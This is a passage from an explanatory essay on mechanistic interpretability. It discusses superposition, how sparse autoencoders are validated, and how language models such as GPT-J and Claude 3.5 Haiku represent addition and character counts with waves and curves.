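| Reconstruction | Share of the variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | How well a written description predicts when a direction is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | How closely single directions match concepts such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
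| Causal editing | Whether changing directions produces precise, targeted changes in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores may be necessary but are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

The restriction to a cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to give it a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. An autoencoder restricted in this way could therefore learn a good deal about the model's real features. This objection does not apply to the version with completely fixed directions, though that version still learned when to activate each direction.

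These results weaken the evidence for any feature count that relies on autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues did not calculate effective features, but if an autoencoder used 73,728 fixed random directions about equally, the formula would give 32 features per dimension whatever the model represented. Good scores on the four tests would not rule out this error.

However, the results do not suggest that language models have spare room. The artificial activations had 32 features per dimension by design, and most of the autoencoders still failed to find them. A language model could be just as crowded, and the autoencoders could fail on it in the same way.

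### Is crowding the main obstacle?

Recent surveys treat superposition as one difficulty among several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists it as one of four core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. Its chapter on open problems has headings for evaluation, incompleteness, scalability, robustness and whether an interpretation matches what is in the model, but none for superposition. The headings don't rank the problems, and superposition may contribute to several of them.

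In their survey, Shi and colleagues put more emphasis on unknown features and weak validation. Researchers usually don't know a trained network's features, so they have to estimate them and judge the estimates indirectly. For example, a description in words may predict accurately when a feature is active even if the network never uses that feature. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from the presence of a feature in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of the scale, while Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition supports a much stronger claim because they tested it by removing the waves and measuring how much worse the network performed.

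Removing the overlap between features would leave other obstacles to reading a language model. Suppose someone widened MLP 1 of Pythia-70M to 5,600 dimensions and gave each effective feature a perpendicular direction. Interference would disappear, along with the misleading connections it creates between features. But a researcher would still have to work out what 5,600 features mean, whereas the modular addition network has only five circles. Two layers of this width would have about 31 million possible connections between them, and the researcher would have no known rule for what the model should compute.

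Conversely, a crowded network can still be readable. One example is Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, whose features and task they knew in advance. The number of features and the lack of a known rule therefore seem to matter at least as much as overlap.

However, overlap makes both of these problems harder. An ordinary linear transformation can't separate the features in a crowded model, so researchers need methods such as sparse autoencoders, and they have no list of true features to check the results against. Weak validation also makes it hard to say how much crowding matters, because the main evidence of how crowded a language model's internal features are comes from the same unreliable autoencoders.

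## Which lessons survive when features share dimensions?

Language models can add, so researchers can check whether lessons from the modular addition network hold in models that must also write French and recall facts. Ordinary addition differs slightly from modular addition because its answers don't wrap around.

### Waves in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. After they trained it further on short questions asking for the sum of two numbers up to 260, it answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. They turned each layer's contribution into a score for every possible answer and split these scores into waves, among which short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. For 15 + 93, one neuron layer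 raised the scores of all even numbers, because the answer, 108, is even.

Long waves can't single out 108, but they favour numbers of about the right size. The researchers filtered out either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) and measured the accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From neuron layers only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
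| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The neuron layers therefore supply most of the information about the answer's rough size, while attention supplies most of the information about remainders. The errors fit this division. Without long waves in the neuron layers, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6.

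The short waves came from pretraining on text. Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on sums alone, starting from random weights. That model had no short waves, reached 94.44% accuracy and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs that used number embeddings from a pretrained model. So a network trained only on a simple exact rule doesn't always learn waves, although the modular addition network did.

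In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three models that had no extra training on arithmetic. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. They propose that the models represent a number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this structure a generalised helix, because a straight line combined with a circle makes a helix. It takes up nine of the 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J's residual stream.

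These periods suit numbers written in base ten. If the four waves count equally, wrong answers score as follows:

| Distance from the right answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Answers that are off by 100 are the hardest to rule out, because only the straight-line part can separate them from the right answer. Answers that are off by 10 are the next hardest. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

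Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a sum, then replacing the activations at that number with the fitted helix's values for the original number. This raised the original answer's logit by 7.21 at the best layer. Restoring the complete original activations raised it by 8.34, so the helix recovers about 86% of the effect. Using the nine directions with the most variance instead raised it by 6.13, and using a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09.

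The helix is an incomplete description of numbers, however. The nine directions with the most variance did better than the helix on multiplication by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16) and on whole-number division by 5.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Building the helix for a + b is the crucial step, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons do it. They suspect the neurons use the trigonometric identities from the modular addition algorithm. They also found that the helix for a + b matters less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

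### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and argue that the models combine many simple rules instead of following one algorithm.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" mostly analyzes Llama3-8B on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It plots each important neuron's activity for every pair of inputs. One neuron fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by some number. For 226 − 68, several such neurons fire at once, and each adds a little to the score for the correct answer, 158.

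When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the prompts to which the rule applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. Switching off neurons from several applicable rules together did far more damage. Prompts the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than prompts it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. But those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score.

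The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Both can be right about the same neuron, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to each neuron's input, while Nikankin and colleagues classified its output. Suppose a neuron receives a wave of period 10 in a + b and fires only near its peak. If it is active for sums that end in 5, for example, Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as following a rule about remainders. A neuron that fires near the peak of a long wave would look like it follows a rule about a range.

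Papers on addition in language models still disagree about whether one shared representation of a + b organises the calculation. A helix for a + b with only nine parameters fits some layers of GPT-J better than the 27 directions with the most variance, which supports a shared representation. Removing one kind of neuron hurts some sums more than others, which suggests separate rules, but this would also happen if each neuron read the shared helix at a different angle. The helix's fit doesn't rule out separate rules either.

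The studies also found different roles for attention. In GPT-2-XL, it supplies much of the information about remainders, while in GPT-J it mostly moves numbers to the last position. The models differ in size and training, so these findings might not contradict each other.

Anthropic traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, using features from a learned dictionary instead of neurons. For 36 + 59, the model uses two routes. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. If "near 92" covers 88 to 97, only 95 fits both. This division between rough size and last digit resembles the one in GPT-2-XL. The feature for sums ending in 5 could also be one point on a circle of period 10, which a dictionary would show as ten separate features.

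The lesson about the algorithm partly survives. Pretrained models represent numbers with waves and use those waves to add. Nobody has isolated the step where a language model combines the waves, so nobody has tested whether it uses the same trigonometry as the modular addition network.

### A curve inside a crowded model

Researchers also learned from the modular addition network to look for shapes, since it represents numbers as points on circles. Anthropic researchers found another such shape in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a task unrelated to arithmetic questions.

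Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how a language model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails or source code. In one example, a line holds at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. Its input is tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the tokens contain, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the two.

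The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985), but it would wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

A curve in six dimensions is a compromise between a straight line, which would require very large activations to keep 150 neighbouring counts distinguishable, and a separate perpendicular direction for every count, which would take 150 dimensions. Nearby counts on the curve have similar activations, and distant ones mostly don't. As the distance between two counts grows, their similarity falls below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, and got the same pattern by squeezing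 150 vectors from a circle into five dimensions.

The character count, like the 113 numbers in the modular addition network, can be described as many overlapping features or as one curved feature. Ten of the ten million features in the researchers' dictionary track the count. One responds at about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another at about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at a time, and their strengths show where the count lies between them. The researchers accept both descriptions. Ringing is interference between features in the first description and a property of the curve in the second.

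To compare the current count with the width of an earlier line, an attention head then rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Its attention to the earlier line break therefore peaks shortly before the current line is full. A single head's output can fail to distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so several heads use different offsets, and their combined outputs give the number of characters left. Near the end of the model, this number and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

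This is the closest parallel in a language model to the geometry of the small networks, and superposition theory suggests why it is so clear. A line of text has a character count at every token, so the count is a dense feature. In the toy models, dense features have their own dimensions even when sparse features share theirs. Claude may therefore contain a small region of low superposition pressure within a crowded space, although nobody has shown that these six dimensions are free of other features. Another reason, suggested by Gurnee and colleagues, is that line breaking is a natural task for language models and Claude does it very well.

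The geometric lesson still holds, but applying it here required a decomposition step. The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned which quantities to look for from the dictionary features. Kantamneni and Tegmark could skip this step because they already expected to find waves.

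Finding such a curve does not show that a model uses it. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines at a fixed width. Ablating (removing) the subspace for the character count had no effect early in training, but began to matter as the curve formed and the model learned to break lines accurately.

### Reading neurons on a few kinds of input

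Nanda and colleagues could describe most neurons in the modular addition network with a formula. The two studies of addition in GPT-J and Llama came surprisingly close to doing the same in models with thousands of times more parameters.

In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the second half of the model. They matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. A match required more than 60% overlap between the prompts that activate the neuron most and the prompts to which the rule applies, so many descriptions are only roughly right. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 1%, and fixed the others at their averages. The model still solved 80% of the sums. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model performed about 75% as well as with the real inputs. The corresponding replacement in the modular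 addition network did not change its accuracy.

Single neurons were readable in these crowded language models because the researchers gave the models only arithmetic prompts. On those prompts, features for French or floppy ears are either absent or constant, so a neuron's activity varies with only a few features. Restricting the inputs therefore reduces much of the crowding without changing the model.

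The resulting description may not hold in other contexts, since a neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 could respond to something unrelated in a recipe. Even a unit that keeps its meaning can be active in unexpected contexts. Nobody would have learned from prompts like "36 + 59" that Claude's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the journal's volume number ends in 6 and the year before its first volume ends in 9, so adding them gives a publication year that ends in 5. When researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

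### What decomposition leaves out

To describe a model on all kinds of input, researchers have to separate the overlapping features first. Shi and colleagues group the methods into four families. Probes, the simplest, look for a property that the researcher names in advance. The other three try to break up part of the model without being told what to find, and each leaves a different kind of error:

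| Method | What it breaks up | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder | A layer's activations, into a few active directions | Activity that the directions don't reproduce, and how the model computes with them |
| Transcoder | A neuron layer's computation, by training a wider, sparser layer to imitate it | The difference between the two layers' outputs |
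| Parameter decomposition | The weights, into a sum of separate parts | The effect of any parts that an explanation leaves out |

A sparse dictionary can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still leave a large error. The ordinary autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B explained 85% of the variance. Because variance is measured in squared distance, the remaining 15% corresponds to a typical error of √0.15, or 39%, of the activations' typical distance from their average. If the missing part contains a rare feature that matters for some behaviour, an explanation built from the dictionary will omit it.

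A dictionary describes only what is in a layer, while a transcoder describes how the layer turns inputs into outputs. A transcoder is therefore more useful for tracing a calculation, but errors build up when transcoders replace several layers. Suppose each of ten replacements adds an error of size 0.1, and later layers neither shrink nor magnify it. The total error is about 0.32 if the errors point in unrelated directions and 1 if they all point the same way. A transcoder could also produce the right outputs in a different way from the original layer, so matching the outputs does not prove that it explains the layer correctly.

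Parameter decomposition avoids the first kind of error if its parts add up exactly to the original weights. Running all the parts then reproduces the model, but this doesn't by itself explain how the model works. An explanation also requires most parts to be unnecessary on any given input, and the error is the change in the model's output when the researcher leaves the unnecessary parts out.

Even an accurate decomposition can make a simple structure look complicated, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. Claude represents the character count as a single curve, but the dictionary splits it into ten features, each with its own connections to other features. The researchers could replace the ten features with a curve because they knew the underlying quantity was a count. They expect this to be much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

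Anthropic says its circuit tracing reveals only part of what happens inside Claude. Reading neurons and weights therefore still works on narrow sets of inputs. For a whole model, it works only with an added decomposition step, and the errors from that step carry over into the explanation.

### Ablation when directions overlap

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of modular addition by removing the waves in one experiment and everything else in another. Both experiments are harder to interpret in a model whose features share dimensions.

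Suppose that a layer stores three features in two dimensions, along the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (−0.6, 0.8). To ablate A, a researcher sets the first coordinate to zero. The table shows what happens when only one feature is active, with value 1, and the network reads each feature along its own direction:

| Active feature | Activations before | Its reading before | Activations after | Its reading after |
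|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 |

The ablation removes A as intended, but B and C each lose 36% of their reading, which is the square of their overlap with A. B and C also now give the same activations, so they can't be told apart. If the task requires distinguishing them, the network will perform worse even on inputs where A is inactive. A researcher who measured only the average loss might conclude that A was responsible for distinguishing B from C.

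Subtracting only A's contribution would be better, but this requires knowing A's value. If A and B are both active at 1, the activations are (1.6, 0.8), and reading along A gives 1.6. Subtracting 1.6 times A has the same effect as the ablation. Subtracting the true amount, 1 times A, would leave (0.6, 0.8), which is B undamaged. A sparse dictionary can give a better estimate of A's value, provided it has found the right features.

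Removing a few dimensions from a wide layer usually does little damage to any one unrelated feature. Removing r of m dimensions removes, on average, r/m of the squared length of a randomly oriented vector. For the nine dimensions of GPT-J's helix, that is about 0.2%. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed these dimensions, addition suffered roughly as much as when they removed all the activity at the same position. Random overlap between the helix and other features can't plausibly explain an effect that large, though features that overlap the helix more than randomly still might.

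Gurnee and colleagues checked in two ways whether removing the subspace for the character count disrupted anything else. They compared it with removing a random subspace of the same size, and they measured the loss separately for line breaks and all other tokens. Removing the count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They warn that a subspace generally can't be assumed to belong only to the features that span it, since others may share it. They consider the experiment more justified here because the count is densely active.

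The opposite test, in which researchers keep the proposed mechanism and remove everything else, transfers less easily. Nanda and colleagues could keep only ten directions because their network did nothing except add. Keeping only the nine helix dimensions throughout GPT-J would remove the information that the model needs about the plus sign, the equals sign and whether to answer with a number.

Nikankin and colleagues got around this by setting every component outside their proposed circuit to its average over arithmetic prompts. These averages preserve what the prompts have in common, such as that the answer should be a number. With only the circuit left intact, the model kept 96% of its full performance, measured by the score of the right answer relative to the highest score. But the circuit still contained whole neuron layers, and the researchers had not yet explained most of the neurons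 in them. They also tested the circuit only on prompts that the model had answered correctly.

Ablation tests still work when features share dimensions, but they need controls and often a decomposition step to separate the target from its neighbours. Near-complete verification is possible for a single task at most. Nobody has tested it on a whole language model, because nobody has an explanation of one to verify.

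### Fewer connections instead of more room

If spare dimensions make small networks readable, developers might try to build language models with more of them. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, take a related approach. They are language models trained with most of their weights held at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* groups weight-sparse training with training for sparse features and sparse attention, as methods that make a model interpretable by design.

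A network can have either sparse weights or spare dimensions without having the other. If 100 neurons represent 100 features along perpendicular directions at random angles to the neurons, no features are in superposition, but connecting every neuron to every feature takes 10,000 weights. Conversely, the code h = f₁ − f₂ puts two features in superposition with only two weights to write them and two to read them. Giving each feature its own neuron also takes four weights, so a limit on the number of weights doesn't favor either arrangement.

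The limit on nonzero weights discourages the network from spreading each feature across several neurons. Storing two features at 45 degrees to two neurons takes four weights to write and four to read, twice as many as aligning each feature with its own neuron. Sparse weights should therefore push features towards single neurons, which spare dimensions alone do not do.

Having few inputs limits how many computations can share a neuron. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, a neuron with 100 inputs helps compute 4,950 different pairwise ANDs. A neuron with five inputs could help compute only ten, so it would be far easier to explain, even if those ten ANDs were unrelated.

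Holding weights at zero limits the solutions training can find, so the lowest loss a sparse network can reach is never below that of a dense network of the same shape, and may be well above it. Developers can compensate by making the sparse network wider. For example, a million weights can fully connect two layers of 1,000 neurons, or make 1% of the possible connections between two layers of 10,000.

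The wider network also has ten times as many dimensions, so if researchers find smaller and clearer circuits in it than in the dense one, they can't tell whether the sparse connections or the extra dimensions are responsible. Small circuits in a weight-sparse model would therefore be evidence that training for interpretability can work, but only weak evidence that spare dimensions make a network readable. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to vary the width while keeping the number of connections per neuron fixed, then vary the connections at a fixed width, and compare models that reach the same loss. Until someone does this, the claim that adding dimensions makes a language model readable is untested.
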